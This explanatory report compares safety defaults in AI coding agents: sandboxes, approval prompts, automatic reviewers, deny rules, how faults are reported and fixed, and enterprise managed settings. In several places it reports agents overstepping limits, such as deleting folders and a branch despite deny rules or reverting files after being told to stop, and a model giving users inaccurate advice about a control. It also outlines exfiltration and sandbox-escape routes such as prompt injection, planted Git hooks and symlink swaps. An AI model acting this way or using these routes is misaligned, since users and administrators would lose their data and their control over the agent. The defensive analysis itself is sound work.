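| Gemini CLI | July 2026 | On | Sandbox off | Sandbox off | Off |
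| Zed | Version 1.14 | When the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox | Commands can't write outside the project or to `.git` | No network for commands or web fetching | None announced |

Codex and Zed rely mainly on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project without asking. If the folder has no version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, presumably because a bad edit would be harder to undo. In Zed, an agent requesting more access must list the permissions it needs and give a reason.

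Claude Code now relies mainly on its reviewer. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared four agents in October and found that Claude Code's sandbox stays off until the user enables it. Cursor combines a sandbox with a reviewer, and its *Run Modes* recommends this setup for most people.

Copilot and Gemini CLI still rely on the user's approval by default. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* says that Copilot's command-line version runs read-only actions without asking and requests approval for the rest. In the VS Code editor, Copilot starts with manual permissions, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, but users can choose to have an AI model judge each action instead. Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* lists a similar model-based checker, which is also off by default.

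The file limits in the table mostly restrict writing. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the OpenAI engineer Wiesen, describes a default mode that can read files almost anywhere. Cursor's default also lets the agent read outside the project. An agent tricked by prompt injection could therefore read a private key in either product. Sending the key out through a command would be harder in Codex, where commands have no network access. Cursor's list of permitted sites includes GitHub and several cloud storage services. An attacker could open an account on one of them and receive the key there, much as the researcher did with Claude Cowork's approved connection to Anthropic.

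Even sandboxes that users turn on themselves have default settings. Copilot's sandbox allows outgoing internet connections by default, as does Gemini CLI's standard profile on macOS, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. Copilot's sandbox also lets commands write to a project's `.git` folder, whereas Codex and Zed protect it. Zed won't unlock the folder even if the agent asks, because an agent could plant a Git hook there that later runs outside the sandbox. But commits also write to this folder, so protecting it interferes with a very common task.

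### How Claude Code stopped asking

In March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described this default as "purposefully conservative" and introduced auto mode as a preview for one type of business plan. Anthropic made auto mode available to everyone on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August.

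This change loosened the approval prompt and added the reviewer as another safeguard. Anthropic justified it partly with its study of paid testers, who refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's results did not change with the length of the session.

Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Anyone can return to manual approval by pressing Shift+Tab or changing a setting.

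Anthropic gave enterprise customers and people who use Claude through a cloud provider more time, so their administrators could review the change. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is also their default in terminal and VS Code sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and team plans.

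Anthropic has also tightened some defaults. Before version 2.1.302, some unattended runs could start in auto mode without anyone choosing it, for example when the user had turned off telemetry (usage reports to Anthropic). Those runs now start in manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or script set up by the developer approves it. A project's settings file can't select auto mode or bypass mode, so a stranger's project can't weaken a user's safeguards in that way.

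Anthropic lets the user choose the default for reading files outside the project. The first time Claude Code tries to read one in auto mode, it asks whether to allow such reads from then on, block them, or ask again next time. A user who chooses to allow or block them is interrupted only once, but has to decide in the middle of a task, when saying yes is easiest.

### Changes at Cursor, Zed and GitHub

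In May 2026, Cursor made a change similar to Anthropic's. According to its changelog, Cursor stopped offering new users a mode called Ask Every Time in version 3.5, on 22 May. A week later, version 3.6 introduced Auto-review as the recommended default. (OpenAI uses the same name for its own reviewer.) New users can still make Cursor ask about everything if they know to choose the Allowlist mode and leave the list empty. Cursor doesn't explain in the changelog why it stopped offering them the old mode.

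On 1 October, Cursor added an option that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project, but left it off by default. As with `.env` files, users who want to keep their secrets from the agent have to find a setting and turn it on.

Zed, by contrast, turned its sandbox on for all users in version 1.14. Like Anthropic, it cites the problem of tedious prompts. But Zed argues that nobody can yet trust an agent to work out which actions the user would want, so it chose limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. Zed already had rules for blocking particular commands, but they are as easy to get around as Claude Code's, so it treats them only as guidelines for a well-behaved agent.

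Copilot's sandbox remained off by default after it left preview. GitHub (2026) released the preview on 2 June and told users to turn it on with a command. On 23 September, GitHub (2026) added local sandboxing to the Copilot app, off by default and configured separately for each project. Its preview status could explain that choice at first, but the sandbox stayed off after GitHub (2026) declared it generally available on 7 October, except where an administrator requires it. GitHub hasn't given a reason. One possible reason, based on its documentation, is that a sandbox that works on one developer's computer may fail on another's.

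### One sandbox for three operating systems

macOS comes with a sandboxing feature called Seatbelt. Linux has similar features, and most coding agents use them through a small program called bubblewrap. Windows has no close equivalent, so when Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox there. Windows users could approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or turn on Full Access and give up the limits altogether.

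Wiesen considered and rejected three Windows features. AppContainer isolates apps whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may start any tool the developer has installed. Windows Sandbox opens a temporary desktop separate from the developer's real files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. The third feature, a trust label, can mark a project folder as "low integrity" so that a low-trust agent can write there and almost nowhere else. However, every other low-trust program on the computer can then write there too.

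Google uses this last method for Gemini CLI's sandbox on Windows. Its documentation warns that files keep the low label after the session ends and that users have to reset it by hand. OpenAI and Google evidently weighed the same risk differently. Google's sandbox is optional, so the labels affect only people who turned it on.

OpenAI's first Windows prototype needed no administrator rights, but its network block was weak. It changed settings that programs normally check before connecting, such as a proxy address, and any program that ignored them could still reach the network. The current design runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks network access for one of them. This works better, but someone with administrator rights has to approve the setup, which can be a problem on a company laptop. OpenAI's documentation still lists a version that doesn't need those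 rights.

GitHub Copilot's sandbox has a similar weakness on Windows. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains that Copilot can limit commands to chosen websites, but on Windows a program can bypass this limit by ignoring the proxy settings and connecting directly. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox forces all connections through the proxy. The Windows sandbox also needs a recent edition of Windows 11 with particular updates.

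Zed, Cursor and Claude Code avoid the problem by sandboxing commands in Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). A Zed user working in an ordinary Windows shell therefore has no sandbox, even though Zed's sandbox is "on by default".

Sandboxing also has gaps on Linux. Zed needs a working copy of bubblewrap that doesn't have the special permission some systems give it. Copilot needs bubblewrap and a networking program called slirp4netns. Codex stopped supporting the first version of WSL when it moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115. Codex's sandbox may not start inside a Docker container, because the container can block operations the sandbox needs.

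### Builds, caches and support

Building software usually requires downloading packages and storing files in caches outside the project. A sandbox that blocks both is safer but breaks routine work. In Codex, the user has to approve a package download or turn on network access. Cursor's list of permitted sites covers the common package sources, so downloads can often work inside the sandbox.

Copilot's sandbox makes larger exceptions by default. Commands inside it can write to shared build caches and read developer tools' configuration, including the access tokens that package managers store. GitHub allows this so installs and builds work. Because the sandbox also allows outgoing connections by default, a malicious install script could probably read one of those tokens and send it away. Copilot does protect Git and GitHub logins with placeholders.

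Some sandbox problems look like faults in the user's own project. If someone blocks access to `.env` before the file exists, Copilot's command-line version creates a folder with that name and leaves it there, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. On Windows computers without the September 2026 update, PowerShell can report the wrong current folder inside the sandbox, and Git commands then fail. On Linux, Cursor's sandbox makes commands appear to run as the root user, so scripts that pass the user's ID to Docker get the wrong number unless they read a separate variable that Cursor provides.

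GitHub and Cursor have to document and support each of these cases. Users who run into one after turning on an optional sandbox at least know that they changed something, but if an update turned the sandbox on for them, they may spend hours looking for a bug in their own code.

### Complaints in both directions

A stricter default can lead users to turn a safeguard off entirely, as happened to a Cursor user who posted *Agents not able to connect to the internet anymore* on the company's forum. The user reported that the agent could no longer run database tests in version 2.0.54 on a Mac, although the database was running and the tests worked when the user ran them directly. The user eventually discovered that an update had turned on a sandbox with no internet access, and switched to running commands without the sandbox.

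Another Cursor user asked why Cursor kept prompting for network access when its default already permitted common developer sites. A reply in *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working* confirmed the behaviour. The agent doesn't have the list of permitted sites, so it requests general network access, which Cursor treats as going beyond the user's settings. The prompts don't appear in the mode that allows all connections, so users who find them annoying have a reason to choose that mode, which has no network protection.

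Other developers find the defaults too loose. InfoQ (2026) reported that after OpenAI described its Windows sandbox, one commenter on X praised it and complained that every other coding agent "treats your filesystem like a playground". But Cursor and Zed also limit where commands can write, and thomas34298 had earlier complained that Codex itself could read private keys outside the project. Cornelißen makes the same point about Claude Code, where commands can read login keys and Amazon credentials even with the sandbox on, unless the user blocks those files.

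Most complaints that the defaults are too strict concern network access, and most complaints that they are too loose concern what the agent can read. A blocked connection stops work immediately, so a vendor that sets defaults by the number of complaints would probably relax network limits first and leave read access open.

### When a sandbox cannot start

If a computer can't enforce the sandbox, the tool can refuse to run commands or run them without it. The Copilot app refuses. It accepts the user's sandbox settings, then checks whether the operating system supports them when the first command shell starts. If it doesn't, the shell stops with an error, and the user can fix the problem and click a button to try again. A command also fails if the system can't enforce one of the rules, for example when Windows can't guarantee that a forbidden folder stays out of reach.

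Zed also refuses to run a command when it can't verify what the sandbox would cover. Suppose the user gives the agent access to a folder inside the project. Just before the command starts, the agent could replace that folder with a link to the user's home directory, and the sandbox would open the home directory instead. Zed detects the switch and doesn't run the command.

Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, it ran there with approval prompts instead. For containers where the sandbox won't start, OpenAI advises developers to secure the container and run Codex inside it with the sandbox and prompts off. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login.

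Vendors also decide what happens when a working sandbox blocks a command. Cursor lets the agent run the command again outside the sandbox if the reviewer agrees. Copilot asks the user, and by default its prompt can also offer to turn off the sandbox for the rest of the session. A command that runs outside Copilot's sandbox may receive real credentials instead of placeholders, so one approval can expose more than the file or website that caused the failure.

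An automatic reviewer can be unavailable too. If auto mode can't run, Claude Code starts the session in manual mode. If Anthropic's server doesn't return a decision on an action, Claude Code denies the action. Codex doesn't run an action when its reviewer fails or takes too long.

It is easier for GitHub to refuse to run commands when the sandbox is unavailable because only people who have turned the sandbox on, or whose employer requires it, see the error. If GitHub turned the sandbox on by default and kept this rule, Copilot's first command would fail for everyone with an older version of Windows or a Linux system without bubblewrap. GitHub would then have to choose between losing some of those users and letting their commands run without the sandbox.

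## How faults in released safeguards are reported and repaired

A developer who blocks a password file and then sees the agent read it will probably report that the block doesn't work. The control may be failing at something it was built to do, in which case it needs a code fix. It may also work as built but cover less than the developer thought, in which case it needs wider coverage or a clearer explanation of its limits. Or the developer may have relied on a written instruction that nothing enforces, and needs an enforced rule instead.

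### Thirty episodes from three issue trackers

Few of the 30 episodes that Yan reconstructed from public reports involved a broken control. A script ranked 1,161 issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI by signs of a consequential action, a limit the user expected and an attempt to step in. Yan then screened 106 issues (the 90 highest-ranked new ones and 16 from an earlier search) and kept 28. One of the 28 contained reports from three people, making 30 episodes in total.

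| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken control | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 deny rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch |
| Control with unclear coverage | 17 | Claude Code loaded a folder's safety rules only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| Instruction treated as a control | 5 | Claude Code deleted five project folders after failing to move them |
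| Capability the user didn't know about | 5 | An agent put the user's sign-in email address into ten commits |

The Gemini CLI user had written the rules and checked that the tool listed them, but still lost the branch twice. It could be restored from a shared copy. The user with the safety rules in a folder had no broken control to report but had a worse outcome. The agent edited files through shell commands, so the rules never loaded. The user noticed days later, after a damaged file had reached the project's history and backups.

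Safeguards can also block legitimate work when it is unclear what they cover. In three episodes, the tool refused an action the user had clearly authorised. In one, Codex's desktop app would not delete files even though the user had given it full access, because a hidden per-task setting overrode the visible one. The app's only explanation was "blocked by policy".

None of the reports described someone noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. This is partly because Yan included only issues that described an event with real consequences, which would rarely include cases where a user spotted the danger in time and refused.

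When people stepped in, they contained the problem fully in six episodes and partly in eight, and failed to contain it in another eight. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then reverted files without checking whether the user had unsaved work in them.

Yan classified all 30 episodes alone and skipped a planned second pass to check for consistency. The sample favours well-documented episodes, so it doesn't support comparisons between the products. New kinds of fault were still appearing in the last batch of issues. For 12 of the episodes, the explanation rests only on the reporter's account. Yan mistakenly describes Claude Code as open source, but this probably had little effect on the findings, because the four explanations confirmed by source code or a maintainer all concern Codex.

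The low number of broken controls is especially hard to generalise from because vendors ask people to report security faults privately, and a search of public issues can't find those reports.

### Secret files in Claude Code

All three kinds of problem appear in the long dispute over how to keep Claude Code away from secret files. Freitag's *Claude Code permissions* gives two reasons for blocking a file. Its contents may be too sensitive to send to Anthropic's servers, or it may come from an outside code library and contain hidden instructions. Anthropic provides a deny rule on reading for this purpose, which the user writes in a settings file.

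Many users instead tried a file called `.claudeignore`, modeled on the `.gitignore` file that developers use to keep files out of Git. Claude itself recommended this when The Register, a technology news site, asked how to stop it from reading `.env`. According to the site's article *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026), the model answered that Claude Code would refuse to read any file listed there. The Register followed this advice in version 2.1.12, but Claude Code still read the secrets.

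Users had been reporting the same problem since at least November 2025, and one had marked an issue "HIGH PRIORITY" two days before The Register's article. Anthropic didn't respond to The Register's request for comment. A deny rule did block the file in the same test, though The Register found other users who had trouble with Claude Code's syntax for file paths.

Strictly speaking, no control had failed, because `.claudeignore` wasn't one, but users could hardly have known that when Anthropic's own model told them it was. The Register argued that Anthropic should state clearly that the file was not an option and correct the model's advice. The uncertainty lasted into April, when eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume, transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) mentioned `.claudeignore` but said that Anthropic had apparently never built it. The post also reported that putting the instruction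 in CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md had not worked. Anthropic now states in its documentation that `.claudeignore` "has no effect" and tells users to move its entries into deny rules.

In the forum thread *Security Issue*, a Cursor user quoted the documentation's statement that Cursor "automatically ignores files in .gitignore" and gave steps to show that it didn't. The documented behavior made the complaint stronger, because either the control or the documentation had to be wrong.

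Claude Code's deny rules also had faults. In October, GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) described how a rule could fail to protect a file when Claude Code reached it through a link, a small file that points to another. Anthropic fixed this, but in February a second advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), gave almost the same description and credited a different discoverer. Neither advisory explains whether the first repair was incomplete or a later change undid it. Anthropic's documentation mentions another fault involving links, fixed in version 2.1.268.

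Many of the other complaints were about gaps in coverage. An agent can reach a file through Claude Code's built-in file tools or through a shell command, and the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* warns that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other. Users reported that deny rules missed some searches of protected folders, file tools supplied by outside servers, and helper agents that the main agent had started.

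theorydelta's *Claude Code deny rules do not enforce across MCP tools* (2026) lists what had happened to these reports by late April. Issue 28008, about folder searches, and issue 5465, about helper agents, were both closed as "not planned". The report about outside file tools was closed as a duplicate. Another issue, about a rule that silently failed to protect a settings file, had gone stale.

theorydelta concludes that the gaps are "unfixed by design". That goes further than the statuses allow, since a bot may have closed the issues, and theorydelta quotes no explanation from Anthropic. The closures do show that these users didn't get the repair they asked for in those issues.

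Anthropic has kept widening the rules' coverage since then. According to its current documentation, a rule that denies reading applies to the built-in file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands. For the built-in search tools, Anthropic promises only a "best-effort attempt". From version 2.1.290, the rules also cover images that users paste by file path. They still don't cover every program that opens files on its own, so Anthropic recommends the sandbox for that, which is off by default.

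Users can also write a rule that has no effect. For example, Claude Code accepts a deny rule that combines the name of its search tool with a folder, but never applies it to a search. The user has to write the rule for the reading tool instead. This is the kind of unclear coverage Yan found most often, because the ineffective rule looks right in the settings file.

Widening a safeguard's coverage can also lead to unnecessary prompts. Version 2.1.259 of Claude Code extended the deny rules to more kinds of shell command, and users then complained that it kept asking about harmless ones, according to Aident's *Claude Code Keeps Prompting for Read(.env)*. Aident advises them not to delete the rule or switch to bypass mode. Users may be tempted to do either, which would leave them with less protection than they had before the repair.

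### Public issues and private reports

Someone who finds a security fault in Claude Code can report it privately through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, in which vendors pay outsiders for finding faults. Under rules it published in May 2026, Anthropic acknowledges a report within three business days and decides at its sole discretion whether the fault is a vulnerability. The reporter must supply a working demonstration and may not disclose the fault until Anthropic gives written permission. Only the first person to report a fault gets paid.

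A confirmed vulnerability may receive a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue that everyone can use to refer to the fault. Both advisories about links have one, and each credits the person who reported the fault. Reporting a fault in a public issue guarantees none of this, but anyone can read the issue, add evidence and see whether the vendor has replied.

The table compares six faults in Claude Code. The statuses of the public issues date from April 2026.

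| Fault | Route | Identifier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rule missed files reached through links, 2025 | Private report | Yes | Fixed by 3 October 2025 |
| Similar fault, 2026 | Private report | Yes | Fixed within 36 days |
| Network sandbox allowed forbidden addresses | Anthropic's own discovery, then a private report | No | Fixed before the report arrived, according to Anthropic |
| Hook's refusal didn't stop some actions | Public issue | None listed | Fixed after version 2.1.114 |
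| Deny rules missed some folder searches | Public issue | None listed | "Not planned" |
| Deny rules didn't apply to helper agents | Public issue | None listed | "Not planned" |

The 36 days run from Terra Security's disclosure of the fault to the advisory of 6 February. The company's *The industry is fixated on AI finding vulnerabilities* dates the disclosure to 1 January 2026. The repair itself was probably quicker, because version 2.1.7, which contained it, came out before the version that The Register tested. Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* reports that Anthropic quickly acknowledged the problem. For the earlier fault, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2025) shows that GitHub reserved the identifier on 22 September and published the record on 3 October. It does not show when the researcher first contacted Anthropic.

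Private reports seem to get quicker and more definite results, though privacy may not be the main reason. A bounty report must include a demonstration, and it usually concerns a specific failure that an engineer can fix. The request to extend deny rules to helper agents, by contrast, would change how permissions work across the product. Vendors also fix faults reported in public issues. After several Codex users reported that resuming a task showed an old version of its history, one of them traced the cause in the published code, and OpenAI merged a fix on 2 September 2026. The fix prevents new cases, but people whose history was already stuck had to edit the saved files by hand.

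A fault with an identifier can still receive conflicting severity ratings. GitLab rates the 2026 fault 7.5 out of 10 (high), while NIST's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026) lists GitHub's rating of 2.3 (low). The two used different versions of the scoring system and different assumptions. GitLab assumed that an attacker needed no help from the user and could expose a lot of confidential data. GitHub assumed that certain conditions had to be in place, that the user played a passive part and that little data would leak. GitHub's view of how the attack works fits Terra's account better, since someone has to run Claude Code on a malicious project, but leaking a live database password would be more than a small loss.

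### A repair without an advisory

The network sandbox fault in the table led to a public argument about what a vendor owes its users after a repair. The sandbox could let a program connect to addresses the user had not approved. According to *Even Claude agrees*, a copy of an article from The Register, a researcher named Guan reported the fault through HackerOne on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because it had already found and fixed the fault.

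ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* dates the fix to 27 March and its release, in version 2.1.88, to 31 March. Guan told SecurityWeek that the fault lasted from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025 until version 2.1.90. By either account, users spent more than five months with a network limit that could fail.

Anthropic didn't assign a CVE identifier or mention the fault in its release notes, and Guan objected to both omissions. Anthropic replied that the fix was in a public code repository where "anyone can view" it. That is true, but few users read code changes, and those who do may not learn from them that their secrets may have leaked. Companies also use automatic scanners that look up known vulnerabilities by identifier, and these can miss a fault that has none. Most users received the fix automatically. The omissions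 mattered more for those who update by hand and for anyone deciding whether to replace passwords that the agent could have sent out before the fix.

### What vendors count as a fault

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods, looked for disclosure policies, which tell outsiders how to report faults, at 264 companies that sell or use AI products. It found that 36% had none, and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Policies most consistently accepted reports about access to data and missing authorisation, and most often excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and hallucinations. Seven companies refused all reports about AI, including the bank Nubank, which called its exclusion temporary. Most of the 264 companies don't make coding agents, but the same exclusions matter for coding agents. Anthropic's bounty excludes problems with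 what the model writes, so a report that Claude ignored a line in CLAUDE.md would probably not qualify.

The makers of OpenCode exclude much more. Their security policy states that the permission system "is not a sandbox", so they don't treat an agent's escape from it as a vulnerability. They also exclude the behaviour of outside tool servers, because users choose to connect them, and malicious settings files, because users control their own settings. This policy is clear, and it is also practical, because a vendor that accepted every gap in its permission rules as a vulnerability could spend its time on endless variations of one problem.

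Anthropic makes a similar argument for particular cases. If a user turns on automatic acceptance of edits, the agent can change any file in the project, and other software may then run what it wrote. Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility. It also warned researchers in May that it was working on a broader fix for faults in the approval prompt and would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. One broad fix may well be better than dozens of small ones, but people who report faults in the meantime may get neither payment nor credit.

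The security company Knostic encountered this view of responsibility when it complained that Claude Code loads `.env` files without asking. *Claude loads secrets without permission* reports that Anthropic's reply only pointed to its general security page, which tells users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." That is reasonable when Claude Code shows a prompt. It is less help with reading files, because Claude Code runs many read-only commands without asking, which leaves users no request to review. Knostic sells security products for AI and has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but that interest doesn't affect this part of its complaint.

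Anthropic's decisions are easier to understand alongside what it promises in its documentation. It accepted the faults involving links because a deny rule had failed to protect a file from a tool the rule was supposed to cover. Anthropic now warns in the documentation that the same rule doesn't cover every program, so a similar leak through an uncovered program looks like a known limit. Anthropic can therefore change what counts as a fault by editing its documentation. Under its bounty rules, it may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk.

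Documenting a safeguard's limits is better than hiding them, but it helps only people who read the documentation. Yan proposes that when someone hands over a task, the agent's interface should show which part of the software enforces each restriction, what the restriction covers and what can switch it off. A developer could then see that a deny rule applies to the file tools but not to every script. Yan presents this as an idea to test, and showing all of it at once could give users one more screen to click through.

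## How organisations require safeguards for their staff

A company can't count on every developer to read the documentation and turn on the right safeguards. With managed settings, an administrator chooses the safeguards once and the tool applies them on every developer's machine.

### Where the policy sits

An administrator can publish the policy online, and the tool downloads it when a developer signs in. Companies that already configure staff computers with device-management software can send the policy through that instead. The simplest method is to put a file in a system folder that ordinary users can't change. On a Mac, Claude Code looks for `managed-settings.json` in `/Library/Application Support/ClaudeCode/`.

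In Claude Code, managed settings, which the company controls, override anything a developer chooses. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists the remaining levels in order of priority: options typed at startup, the developer's private settings for the project, the project's shared settings, and the developer's general settings. A deny rule set at any level applies, so developers can add to the company's restrictions but can't remove them.

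In Claude Code, developers can add their own allow rules to those in their organisation's policy, which administrators may not expect. If the policy allows only test commands to run without a prompt, a developer can still add a rule that allows every Python command. Administrators can prevent this with a setting that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except those in the policy. The setting also disables any stricter rules developers have written for themselves, so Anthropic advises administrators to copy the useful ones into the policy.

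### Forbidding bypass mode and requiring a sandbox

Suppose a company wants to forbid bypass mode in GitHub Copilot and make the agent's commands run in a sandbox. Its administrator saves these settings in a private GitHub repository:

```json
{
  "permissions": { "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable" },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowBypass": false
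  }
}
```

Copilot downloads the file each time a developer signs in and refreshes it hourly, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026).

Under GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, the `--yolo` option, which normally turns off approval prompts in Copilot's command-line version, has no effect. Copilot also blocks the `/yolo` command during a session. In VS Code, the automatic-approval setting is off, and developers can't turn it on.

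An organisation needs all three sandbox settings to prevent developers from using Copilot without the sandbox. With `enabled` alone, a developer can't start Copilot without the sandbox, but can still turn it off for the rest of the session when prompted about running a blocked command outside it. Setting `allowBypass` to false prevents this. The third setting, `failIfUnavailable`, blocks the model and all its tools on a computer that can't run the sandbox until someone fixes the problem. Without this setting, Copilot's command-line version can skip a downloaded sandbox requirement on an unsupported computer.

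Even with these settings, developers can turn on "assisted permissions", which lets commands that Copilot classifies as safe run without manual approval. An administrator can forbid that mode separately, or write an "ask" rule for particular actions such as `git push`. Copilot then requests approval every time, even if the developer approved the same command earlier.

GitHub declared Copilot's local sandbox generally available on 7 October 2026, at no extra cost. The sandbox is off by default, but GitHub says organisations can require it through policies that developers can't weaken. When an organisation does so, GitHub blocks connections from older versions of Copilot that don't support the setting.

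A policy can look correct and still not work on a particular machine. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* advises administrators to try a harmless operation that the policy should block, and to check what ran instead of relying on the agent's answer. GitHub recommends starting with a small group of devices.

### How the three products differ

The table compares the administrator controls in Claude Code and Copilot as of November 2026 and in Codex as of June.

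| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the online policy | Anthropic's admin console | OpenAI's admin page | Private GitHub repository |
| Plan needed for the online policy | Team or Enterprise | ChatGPT Business or Enterprise | Copilot Business or Enterprise |
| Several policies on one machine | Highest-ranked one applies, with some exceptions | Highest-ranked one applies for each setting, and others fill the gaps | Depends on the setting, but the strictest applies to bypass mode |
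| Developer asks for forbidden bypass mode | Mode is unavailable | Codex uses a permitted mode and notifies the developer | Request has no effect |
| Sandbox requirement | Administrator turns it on | Administrator limits the permitted sandbox modes | Administrator turns it on |
| Online policy can't be downloaded | Uses a saved copy, or usually starts without the policy | Uses a valid saved copy, or starts without the policy | Can use a saved copy |

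In Codex, administrators can rule out Full Access by permitting only the read-only mode and the mode that can write to the project. According to OpenAI, the interface then stops developers from selecting any other mode. Administrators can also require automatic review and replace part of the reviewer's instructions, for example to list the company's trusted servers. Their command rules can make Codex ask for approval or refuse to run a command, but can't grant permission.

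Other coding agents have similar controls. Mistral gives the administrator's configuration priority over command-line options and project settings. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* includes a setting that forces the agent to run in a sandbox. Only the command-line version of the agent applies that setting, even though the desktop app reads the same file.

### When the policy doesn't apply

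If a vendor's server is down, the tool can either stop developers from working or let them work without the latest policy. Claude Code and Copilot let administrators require a fresh policy download at every start. Anthropic warns that nobody can start Claude Code with this setting if the server is unreachable. By default, Claude Code usually starts without the policy on a new machine that can't download it, and shows a warning, although Anthropic can require the policy for some business logins.

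A company can also cancel most of its own policy by accident. If it installs a strict policy on every computer and an employee later sets one unrelated option in Anthropic's admin console, Claude Code by default follows the console and ignores most of the strict policy. It shows no warning, though a developer can run the `/status` command to see which policy it skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can combine the policies instead.

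Anthropic has become stricter about damaged policy files. In August 2026, Claude Code ignored a policy file that wasn't valid JSON (the format these files use) and applied its other settings, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*. By late November, such a file stopped it from starting. But Claude Code still starts without a policy if an administrator has restricted the file so that Claude Code can't read it and no other policy exists.

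Developers can get around some policies. Anthropic calls its downloaded settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because developers using a computer their employer doesn't manage can bypass them without administrator rights. For example, Claude Code skips the download if the developer sets it to reach Claude through another provider. A policy stored on the device is harder to avoid. Developers with administrator rights can edit it, but device-management software can keep restoring the original.

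Many companies will need both a policy stored on each laptop and one set in the admin console. The laptop policy doesn't apply to Claude Code sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, and the admin console policy doesn't apply to Claude Cowork. Automated jobs that sign in with a key from Anthropic's separate developer console don't receive the company's usual downloaded policy.

### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

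OpenAI (2026) published parts of its own configuration on 8 May, in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Employees can't choose Full Access. When Codex needs to leave the sandbox, OpenAI's automatic reviewer can approve the request in the employee's place.

The network policy allows expected destinations, such as OpenAI's own sites and Microsoft's login page. It blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text and an agent could easily leak a secret. Codex needs approval to contact an unfamiliar site. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages, which makes Codex less likely to read instructions that an attacker has just planted on a live page.

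OpenAI's command rules let Codex run common harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval. One published rule allows it to view pull requests. Another allows three commands for inspecting Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of servers. One of these commands, `kubectl get`, can also retrieve stored passwords. The risk depends on the employee's access to the cluster and on any stricter rules that OpenAI hasn't published.

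Employees must sign in through OpenAI's company workspace. This keeps their activity in the company's records and stops them from using a personal account to avoid its policy. Codex's logs include the employee's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. If security software reports something unusual on a laptop, an AI system reads these logs to work out what the employee asked for and sends its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the network limits interrupt people and where to adjust them.

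Prompts can contain confidential material, and OpenAI advises customers to leave prompt logging off unless their policy explicitly allows it, though its own published configuration turns logging on. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* warns that Anthropic's compliance records don't capture every command or file access, so companies that use Claude Code may have to combine them with other logs.

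OpenAI's account is a useful working example, but it also advertises Codex's business features. It contains no figures on how many employees the policy covers or how many harmful actions it has stopped.

### What customers tell their staff

The University of Vermont's guidance, updated on 31 August 2026, explains Claude Code's controls to staff and offers an example settings file for them to copy. The university says the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude Code reads.

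The guidance also describes a weakness in the sandbox's file rules. If one rule forbids sandboxed commands from reading a folder and another allows it, the allow rule takes precedence, so users can widen their own access. This is easy to miss because deny rules take precedence in Claude Code's ordinary permissions. An administrator can stop users from widening their access with a setting that accepts only the organisation's list of readable folders. Claude Code accepts this setting only from an administrator, so a file that staff copy for themselves can't impose the limit.

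A company can also use a shared default to reduce interruptions, as Garner Health did with auto mode. Garner Health's figure of 550 employees is the number who received the new default, not the number who kept it.

### Do large customers drive adoption?

GitHub clearly designed its administrator controls for large customers. In June 2026, it announced the ban on bypass mode as the first governance feature for its enterprise-managed settings (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). On 8 July, it added the option to deliver the settings through device-management software (GitHub, 2026). On 27 July, it extended the policy to the Copilot app and cloud agent, and told administrators that they were accountable for governing everywhere their developers work (GitHub, 2026). A week later, it let administrators vary the policy by team, so that large enterprises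 wouldn't need one central group to make every change (GitHub, 2026).

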